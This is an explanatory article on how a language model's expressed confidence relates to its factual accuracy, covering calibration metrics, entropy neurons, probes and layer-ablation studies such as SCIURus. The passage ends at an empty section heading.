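# How Changing a Language Model's Expressed Confidence Affects Its Factual Accuracy

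## What expressed confidence is and how its changes can cost accuracy

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it answers a factual question, it usually indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. This indication, called the model's expressed confidence, is a percentage if the user asks for one and otherwise a phrase such as "almost certainly" or "I think". Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct.

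Most chat models fall short of this by sounding too sure. Part of the cause is instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13.

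Researchers have tried to close that gap by switching off parts of the network, pushing its internal signals in a chosen direction, and retraining it. But the same network also stores the model's factual knowledge. If confidence and knowledge depend on the same parts, making the model sound less sure may also make it give fewer correct answers.

### Three things called confidence

Token confidence is a property of the model's next-token probabilities. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Token confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability. Researchers often measure it by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when a single token has probability one and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In another method, called P(True), they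 show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "True".

The internal correctness estimate is a signal in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) that never appears in the output. A small separate classifier can use this signal to predict whether the answer will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that never mentioned confidence. They had the model answer each question 50 times and found that its activations along a single direction correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers.

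Expressed confidence is what the reader sees, and it can differ widely from the other two. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17 points when they read confidence from the answer tokens, 23 points with P(True), and 51 points when the model wrote out a percentage. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, with gaps of 4.4 points for a classifier reading the activations and 9.3 points for the stated probability. These results don't settle how the signals rank in general, because earlier comparisons disagreed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal does best can change with how the comparison is set up, even for identical answers.

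A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to answer more than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The rating predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, which was not true of token confidence. In one model, Gemma 4, pushing the activations along a direction tied to stated confidence changed how often the model declined to answer. Changing expressed confidence could therefore lower accuracy by making a model decline questions it would have answered correctly.

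### Inside the network

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer in turn reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, where all later layers can read it.

Attention heads and MLP layers do the writing. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, for instance from a country's name to the point where the model must produce its capital. MLP layers work on one token position at a time and consist of thousands of simple units called neurons. Much of the research on factual recall places stored associations in the MLP layers.

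Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced stated confidence through this structure in Gemma 3 27B, which has about 60 layers. Around layers 21 to 25, attention moves information from the answer tokens to the line break just after the answer. The model stores this signal before any rating has been requested, and the signal contains more information than the token probabilities. When a rating is requested, the model retrieves the signal about ten layers later, at the position where it writes the rating.

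Findings of this kind rest on a few tools.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see what depends on it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues partly disrupted the confidence ratings when they replaced the activations at the line break after the answer with average activations. The same replacement one token later had no effect.

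Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *v̂* is the direction and α is the strength of the push. To find a direction for confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question with eleven prompts that called for different levels of certainty. They then subtracted the average activation of the low-confidence replies from that of the high-confidence ones.

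They also found that the directions for stated confidence and for the internal correctness estimate are almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). This suggests that one can be changed without changing the other, but does not guarantee it. Networks normalize the residual stream, rescaling it to a fixed length, before they read from it, so a large enough addition in any direction shrinks everything else. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one set of invented biographies and then on another. Early in the second stage, all the old facts shifted together in one direction, normalization scaled down the part that distinguished them from each other, and recall collapsed. Their shift came from training, but a large enough shift from steering should shrink the other components in the same way.

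### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. The ideal score is zero.

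The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between the confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *c<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that an improvement therefore does not prove better calibration.

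AUROC measures only the second ability, discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination. Because AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, lowering every stated number by ten points does not change it.

Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts. When coverage is below 100%, "accuracy" is ambiguous because it can mean the share of all questions answered correctly or the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

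### Lost, withheld and switched answers

There are three possible reasons why a model gives fewer right answers after someone changes its expressed confidence. It may have lost a fact, meaning that no reasonable way of asking gets the right answer. It may be withholding an answer it still has, as can happen after training on refusals. Or it may have switched answers, meaning that it still has the fact but now ranks another answer higher. The collapse that Palit and colleagues observed was a switch. In a simplified version of their model, the answers to old and new questions came from separate halves of the vocabulary. At the worst point, the correct answer to most old questions still ranked first within its own half, but an answer from the other half ranked first overall.

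A score from one benchmark cannot show whether a model lacks an answer or has it but declines to give it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Of the questions each model attempted, the newer one got 46% right and the older one 24%. These figures do not show whether the newer model had the answers to some of the questions it declined.

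The direct way to test whether a model is withholding answers it knows is to make it answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false questions and added "Unknown" as an option, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points. When they repeated the declined questions without that option, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models can answer a share *k* of these questions and guess the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, so *k* is about 0.32, meaning that the models could have answered roughly a third of the questions they declined. The questions tested deduction rather than recall, so the method applies to factual questions better than this estimate does. Even a meaningless extra option such as "Cerulean" led to nearly as many refusals as "Unknown".

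A wrong answer to one question is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact, because asking in another way may uncover it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out their reasoning. The models had particular trouble with reverse questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when the questions were multiple-choice.

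Repeated sampling, in which the researcher draws many answers and looks for the right one, can also miss facts a model knows, so it can prove that a fact survives but not that it is gone. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers per question from three open-weight models and trained a probe to score candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries. Measured by how well right answers ranked above wrong ones, the probe revealed about 40% more knowledge overall than the best method based on token probabilities.

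Where retraining is possible, it provides a stronger check of whether a model has lost knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that seemed to forget an old task within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old material and tested it on the other half, which the retraining could not have taught it. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining came after all of the new training.

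When models can withhold answers, their accuracy should also be compared at equal coverage. This means ranking each model's answers by confidence, keeping the same share of the most confident ones from each, and comparing accuracy on those. A model that only refuses more often gains nothing in this comparison. Sometimes coverage and accuracy improve together, which makes the comparison easy. For example, Terven and colleagues left a model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which ones to show. On trivia questions, coverage rose from 20% to 31%, while the error rate among the answers shown fell from 23% to 14.5%.

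### A worked example

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives 90% confidence every time has an ECE of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, because all its answers fall in one bin. Here are three ways its behaviour might change.

| Behaviour | Right answers | Attempts | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: always says 90% | 60 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| (a) Always says 60% | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
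| (b) Declines 30 questions, still says 90% | 52 | 70 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| (c) Loses six facts, always says 54% | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly can achieve perfect calibration without losing accuracy by always stating 60% confidence, but this doesn't help a user tell which 40 answers are wrong. Several papers warn about this. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) notes that expected calibration error (ECE) gives the same perfect score to a useless constant and to an oracle that identifies which answers are right.

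The model that declines 30 questions answers 74% of the rest correctly, compared with 60% for the original model. It would have answered only 8 of those 30 correctly. The original model's confidence never varies, so any 70 of its answers would include about 42 right ones, compared with 52 for the model that declines. Still, the user receives eight fewer correct answers than before, and only a test that forces the model to answer every question would recover them.

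The model that has lost six facts still has a perfect ECE, and its Brier score improves too. For a model with accuracy *a* that always states the same confidence *p*, the Brier score equals (*p* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). Fixing the overconfidence removes 0.09 from the first term, while losing six facts adds less than 0.01 to the second. Anyone who compared only calibration scores before and after the change would therefore conclude that it had succeeded.

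At the extreme, a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and get a perfect score of zero on both measures. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) kept a separate reward for correct answers during calibration training, partly to rule out such solutions.

### Temperature scaling as the zero-cost reference

Temperature scaling is one way to change token confidence without changing the top answer. It divides all logits by the same positive number *T* before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it a standard remedy for overconfident classifiers. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a logit of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With *T* = 2, they become 51%, 31% and 19%. Canberra's probability falls but remains the highest, because dividing all the logits by the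 same positive number cannot change their order.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. More flexible methods, which mix the logits of different answers, may fit the data better but can change which answer scores highest.

The guarantee holds only when the model always outputs its most probable token. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat systems commonly do, the chance of "Canberra" in the example falls from 67% to 51%. Temperature scaling also doesn't teach the model to write a better percentage. But it shows that token confidence can be lowered without changing any top answer, and other methods should be held to that standard. Some neurons inside trained models rescale the logits in much the same way and come close to meeting it.

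## Neurons that change token confidence without reordering the tokens

The last layer of many language models contains a few neurons that work much like a temperature setting. They flatten or sharpen the next-token probabilities but rarely change which token ranks first. Wes Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons after noticing that raising their activation in GPT-2 changes the entropy of its output. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These neurons are the clearest known case of a trained network adjusting its confidence separately from its answers, though they adjust only token confidence.

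### How entropy neurons shrink the logits

Each neuron in an MLP layer has a fixed vector of output weights and an activation, a number that depends on the input. The neuron multiplies the vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to produce one logit per token.

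Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, yet those weights have almost no direct effect on the logits. This is odd, because training usually penalizes large weights and should have shrunk them if they did nothing useful. To find such neurons in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues compared the length of each neuron's output vector *w* with the variance of its effect across the vocabulary:

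$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

Here *u<sub>t</sub>* is the row of the unembedding matrix for token *t*. A low variance means that the neuron changes all logits by roughly the same amount, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. They selected six neurons with long vectors and low variance.

They then used singular value decomposition to split GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to each. The response drops to nearly zero from about the 755th direction on, so the last dozen or so directions form an effective null space. All six neurons write almost exclusively into this space.

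Their output still matters because of LayerNorm, the normalization step just before the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the stream are *m* and σ, while γ and β are learned during training. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The neuron's activation rises, which adds a long vector to the stream in the ignored directions.
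2. The stream becomes longer, so σ grows.
3. LayerNorm divides the whole stream by the larger σ, including the parts that determine the next token.
4. The unembedding matrix discards the added vector, and all the logits come out smaller by about the same factor.

If the added vector is as long as the rest of the stream and perpendicular to it, the total length grows by a factor of √2 and the logits shrink to about 0.7 of their original size. Suppose three tokens have logits of 3, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Scaling the logits by 0.7 changes them to 2.1, 0.7 and 0, and the probabilities to about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.75. Temperature scaling with *T* = 1.43 would do the same, but a neuron's activation depends on the context, so the network can apply a different temperature at every token.

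These neurons' effect is close to temperature scaling but not identical. LayerNorm adds β after the division, so β's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink, and what the neurons write to the unembedding matrix's null space still changes the logits slightly. Two tokens with nearly equal logits could therefore swap ranks.

### Isolating the route through LayerNorm

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by ablating each neuron, which meant fixing its activation at its average over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, under two conditions. In the first, LayerNorm recomputed σ as usual, so the change reflected the neuron's total effect. In the second, they held σ at its original value, which left only the neuron's direct effect on the logits.

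For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they differed widely, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, most of the effect reaches the logits by a route that can change their order.

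The most direct evidence on whether these neurons reorder tokens comes from Llama 2 7B. Stolfo and colleagues ablated the model's final-layer neurons across 4,000 tokens and recorded the change in entropy and how often the top prediction changed. Ablating a group of neurons that act through LayerNorm changed the entropy considerably but had minimal effect on the top prediction.

### Hedging on repeated text

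One neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, raises the entropy of the model's predictions. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model was nearly certain, wrongly, that "otherapy" would follow "Mes". The neuron had lowered that certainty and so limited the loss, which Stolfo and colleagues describe as hedging.

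The neuron has its strongest effect on repeated text. When a passage repeats in a model's input, the model can predict the next token by copying from the earlier occurrence, a behaviour called induction, and it becomes very confident. The researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token input, then capped the neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half. Entropy fell by up to 70%. On natural text containing a repeated run of six tokens, it fell by at most 20%, so the 70% figure overstates the neuron's role in ordinary use.

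The signal that activates this neuron seems to carry little information about the answer. Induction depends on attention heads that look up what followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When the researchers disabled the most important of these heads, the neuron's activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, which removed details specific to the text, the activation fell only to about 8. Most of the head's influence on the neuron therefore comes from a general signal that text is repeating.

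### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second kind of neuron that regulates token confidence, called token frequency neurons, which can change the ranking of tokens. When a language model is unsure what comes next, its predictions move towards the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. Token frequency neurons control how far they move by adding to or subtracting from each token's logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of that token's frequency.

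Suppose a rare token has a logit of 2.0 and a token a hundred times as common has a logit of 1.8. If a neuron adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency, the common token gains 0.46 relative to the rare one and overtakes it. Multiplying both logits by the same positive number could not have changed their order. If the rare token was the right answer, perhaps part of an unusual name, the model would now get the question wrong.

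The researchers identified these neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, using an ablation like the one for LayerNorm. They ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once while holding constant the component of the logits that follows token frequency. For some neurons, ablation affected the loss much less when that component was held constant.

Raising the activation of one of these neurons makes the output more like the token frequency distribution and lowers the model's confidence, but it unexpectedly does so by suppressing common tokens. The proposed explanation is that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so matching the true frequencies more closely requires making those tokens less likely. The neuron still changes the logits of common and rare tokens by different amounts, so it can reorder them.

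### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from the GPT-2 family. They replaced the σ in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one at a time, fine-tuning the model between replacements so it could adjust. GPT-2 Medium needed 500 training steps. Its loss on a filtered sample of varied text rose from 2.54 to 2.64, so it still worked nearly as well as before.

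They then fixed the activations of its three strongest entropy neurons at their averages. In the original GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by over 3% while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither changed. The three neurons still had large weights that pointed mostly into the null space, but they could no longer affect the output. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy for just as long with LayerNorm in place. The neurons still had an effect in this copy, but it was weaker than in the original, so fine-tuning itself accounts for some of the loss of function.

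The test is strong evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence that answers stay the same, because changes in loss can cancel out in the average. Making a model more confident lowers its loss where it is right and raises it where it is wrong. A change of 0.1% would also be compatible with some reordering of the tokens.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and expected calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The disabled neurons probably explain only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but a 2% difference in loss remained. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

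### When answers do change

None of these experiments asked the models factual questions. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having five models complete prompts that began with a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could answer from stored knowledge (France), copy the false statement (Italy) or say something else. The models always output their most probable token, so a neuron that only rescaled the logits could not have changed any answer.

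Ablating the entropy neurons moved between 0.1% (Pythia 1.4B) and 1.0% (Phi-1.5) of prompts from one of the three categories to another. In most of the models, ablating almost any random set of the same number of neurons moved fewer. Phi-1.5, for example, correctly named English as Kentucky's official language even though the prompt said Japanese, but it answered Japanese after the ablation. The model probably still stored the fact, since it had only switched to the answer given in its prompt.

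Answers from stored knowledge mostly survived:

| Model | Stored-knowledge answers kept, entropy neurons ablated | Kept, random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 93.8% | 96.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 100% | 99.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.1% | 99.1% |

These figures come from prompts designed to mislead the model, where the stored answer and the false one compete. The margin between the top two answers may be wider on ordinary questions.

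The separation between confidence and token order also depends on keeping activations near their usual values. When Tighidet and colleagues set Llama 3 8B's entropy neurons to the upper end of their normal range, about three standard deviations above the mean, 99.5% of its answers changed category. This is probably because the null space is only approximate, so a very large activation amplifies the neurons' small direct effect on the logits while LayerNorm shrinks everything else the model had computed.

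### Token confidence is not expressed confidence

No published experiment appears to have changed entropy neurons and measured the effect on a model's stated confidence. The effect would probably be small, because a model generates a rating such as "90%" as tokens, and a neuron that only rescales the logits cannot change which number is most probable. The neuron also cannot influence the rating indirectly, because it is in the last layer and no later layer uses its output. If the model samples its tokens at random, changing the neuron could make the stated number more variable and could also change the answer itself.

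Studies of stated confidence suggest the same. Kumaran and colleagues mention the entropy neurons but did not test them. In Gemma 3 27B, they found that the probabilities of the answer tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break after the answer explained 38%. Steering the model at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the confidence rating. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-14B's confidence ratings with two measures based on its output probabilities. Ratings rose with the probability of the answer in 15 of 16 settings, but their relation to low entropy was weaker and often negative. The two results are hard to compare directly because the entropy comparison used the model's average rating over all the answer options.

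Entropy neurons also don't seem to account for the overconfidence that instruction tuning produces. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for them in models before and after this training and found largely the same neurons, with very similar weights. The comparison doesn't show whether earlier layers activate them differently after training.

Researchers have tested these neurons only in models that are small or old by current standards, from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Llama 3 8B. Larger models may rely on them less. The strength of the mechanism may also depend on how a model was trained. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M and found a more pronounced null space in the one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

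Other parts of the network regulate token confidence too. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) examined several open-weight models layer by layer on MMLU and found that the upper layers adjust confidence after the model's answer is fixed.

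## Removing layers to see whether uncertainty and correct answers share machinery

Entropy neurons act in the last layer, after the network has mostly computed its answer. An internal estimate of whether the answer is right could instead come from the earlier computation that produces the answer, in which case changing the estimate might damage the answer. The main evidence for such a link comes from *SCIURus*, in which Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of eight language models and measured the effect on correct answers and on a probe that estimates correctness. Most of the parts that mattered for the answers also mattered for the probe.

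Their explanation, the shared circuits hypothesis, is that the circuits that answer a question also produce the information about how uncertain the answer is. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. The alternative is that other circuits produce this information, either by processing signals from the question-answering circuits or by calculating it independently.

### A probe that predicts the share of right answers

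Teplica and colleagues had each model answer every question 32 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained a logistic classifier, or probe, to predict that share from the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer. If a model got a question right 47% of the time, the probe's target was 0.47. The probe makes its estimate before the model has written any of its answer.

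The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 2 to 13 billion parameters. The five datasets were TriviaQA and WebQuestions (short factual questions), MMLU and ARC (multiple-choice exams), and CounterFact (simple facts about named subjects). The probes were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error below 0.07 in all but one case, but they were only moderately good at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On TriviaQA they sorted 69–78% correctly, where 50% is chance.

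### Restoring one location at a time

Causal tracing finds the places in a network that carry the information needed for an answer. It takes three kinds of run, here for the question "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the question normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the input vectors for the name with zeros, so the model cannot tell whom the question is about.
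3. In each restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy back the clean activation at one location, meaning one layer at one token.

If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored location carries information that the answer depends on. Teplica and colleagues measured *m*, the probability of the right answer's first token, and *p*, the probe's output. If answers and uncertainty share circuits, restoring a location should recover the same proportion of both:

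$$\frac{\hat{m}_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose corruption lowers *m* from 0.9 to 0.1 and *p* from 0.7 to 0.3. If restoring a location raises *p* to 0.6, it has recovered three quarters of the probe's loss, so the formula predicts that *m* will rise to 0.7.

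The researchers tested this on 100 CounterFact questions per model, leaving out those where the right answer had a probability of 5% or less in the clean run. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. R² exceeded 0.6 in most cases, and in 403 of 414 tests the fit was significantly better than with randomly shuffled locations.

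The important locations formed two clusters, one in the earlier layers at the subject's name and one in later layers at the last token. The match was not exact, though, as the answer and the uncertainty information often reached the last token through attention heads in different layers. Interventions also generally affected the probe more than the answer. For the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run.

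### Removing one layer, then many

Teplica and colleagues also removed whole attention or MLP layers by setting their output to zero. In the leave-one-out version, they removed one at a time and predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's average output changed:

$$m_{\text{clean}} - \hat{m}_{\text{ablated}} = |p_{\text{ablated}} - p_{\text{clean}}|$$

Here *m* is the model's accuracy over whole answers. The formula uses the absolute change because severe damage can raise the probe's output while accuracy falls. A model that becomes more confident as it becomes less accurate therefore still counts as evidence for the hypothesis.

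The predictions beat chance in 36 of 38 pairs of model and dataset. The paper's text reports a median R² of 0.33, although the 38 values in its appendix have a median of about 0.5. They range from 0.93 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA to −0.81 for Llama 2 13B Chat on WebQuestions. Predictions could beat chance here and still be inaccurate. For the base version of Llama 2 13B on WebQuestions, they beat nearly every random shuffling of the layers, but R² was −0.78, which means always guessing the average would have done better.

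A simpler method used the probe's output after the removal as the prediction of the model's new accuracy. For this to work, the output must move in the right direction and reach roughly the right level. The method beat chance in 27 of the 38 pairs, and in those cases the probe seems to have stayed at least partly calibrated on average, even after the removal.

Large models often tolerate the loss of a single layer, so the researchers also removed random subsets, giving each attention or MLP layer a 20% chance of removal. In a 32-layer model, this removes about 13 of the 64 attention and MLP layers. After 2,000 trials per pair, they fitted one linear regression to predict accuracy from the list of removed layers and another to predict the probe's output. Each coefficient estimates how much one layer contributes. The two sets of coefficients correlated significantly in 31 of 32 pairs, but the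 correlation was often weak, with a median R² of about 0.2. The accuracy regressions usually explained less than 20% of the variation in accuracy.

### General damage

Some of the agreement between accuracy and the probe may come from layers the network needs for everything. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that removing an early or late MLP layer can leave a model unable to write coherent text. That would ruin the answers and disturb almost any probe, even if the layer had nothing to do with uncertainty. Shuffling the layers does not rule this out, because a layer the whole network depends on will stand out in both measurements.

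One of the best fits suggests general damage to the network. On one set of ARC questions, the probe for Llama 2 13B classified questions as answerable or unanswerable no better than chance, though it may still have ranked them somewhat better than chance. But its average output tracked the model's accuracy across layer removals with an R² of 0.84. The probe could therefore reflect the network's overall condition while containing little information about which questions the model could answer.

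The researchers repeated the leave-one-out test on simple arithmetic, which depends much less on stored facts, and the results were better than chance in 11 of 12 cases. This is consistent with a shared circuit that serves many tasks, but also with general damage to the model.

### Why shared layers need not mean lost facts

Even if general damage explains none of the agreement, making a model less confident won't necessarily make it give fewer correct answers. Removing a layer removes everything it writes to the residual stream, whereas an intervention on a single direction could leave the layer's other signals nearly unchanged.

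The probe's estimate may also depend on the answer without affecting it. Suppose layer 10 retrieves a fact and a later step estimates correctness from the strength of that retrieval. Removing layer 10 would destroy the answer and lower the estimate, just as the shared circuits hypothesis predicts, but changing the later step would alter only the estimate. In *SCIURus*, the probe is such a later step and lies outside the network, so removing layers cannot show what happens when only that step changes.

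Teplica and colleagues disabled the parts of the model that supply knowledge and measured the effect on its estimate of whether its answers were correct. Anyone who wants to correct an overconfident model needs the opposite experiment, to find out how changing the model's confidence affects its knowledge.

The probe's output is also different from the confidence rating a user sees. The probe reads the last token before the answer, and Kumaran and colleagues could not change Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings by intervening there, so the model appears to produce its stated ratings through a partly separate pathway.

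### Where later studies find uncertainty

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, looked for where uncertainty appears in the network by applying causal tracing to a model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it could answer a question correctly. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the strongest effect came about two thirds of the way through the layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 across six wordings of the yes-or-no question.

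They contrast this with earlier work on GPT models, which placed factual recall about a third of the way through the model. This would support the idea that self-judgment is a later step that uses the recalled information, but the comparison is loose because the two results come from different models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports two sites of recall in all four models it examined: an early one in the MLP layers at the subject's last token, and a late one at the answer position, where attention dominates. The late peak for self-judgment could overlap with this late recall site.

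Causal tracing is also unreliable at the scale of single layers. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a likely reason. They let information about a subject pass through only a few chosen layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and filled the skipped layers with activations for a different subject. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved through at least one alternative set. Removing a single layer may therefore leave an answer intact even if the model normally uses that layer to find it. This redundancy might also explain why interventions in *SCIURus* disturbed the probe more than the answer.

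Other studies test only where a probe can read uncertainty. In *KA2L* (2026), probes generally performed better at deeper layers, improving steadily in Llama 3.1 8B and levelling off earlier in Phi-3.5-mini. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, got their best results from layer 17 of Qwen3.5-9B and found most of the usable signal in the answer tokens. Probe results don't show where the model computes correctness. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, could read confidence at several positions where steering had no effect.

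Uncertainty can also be located by the kind of signal or by the moment in the text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the updates that components write, the activations, the token probabilities and the meanings of sampled answers. On one maths question, a small model's answers suggested certainty because they kept giving the same wrong result, but its activations lay near a direction associated with doubt. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) followed four kinds of doubt, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence, token by token through a model's written reasoning. *SCIURus* used short answers without reasoning, so it could not observe doubt that arises partway through reasoning.

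### Removing judgment and watching recall

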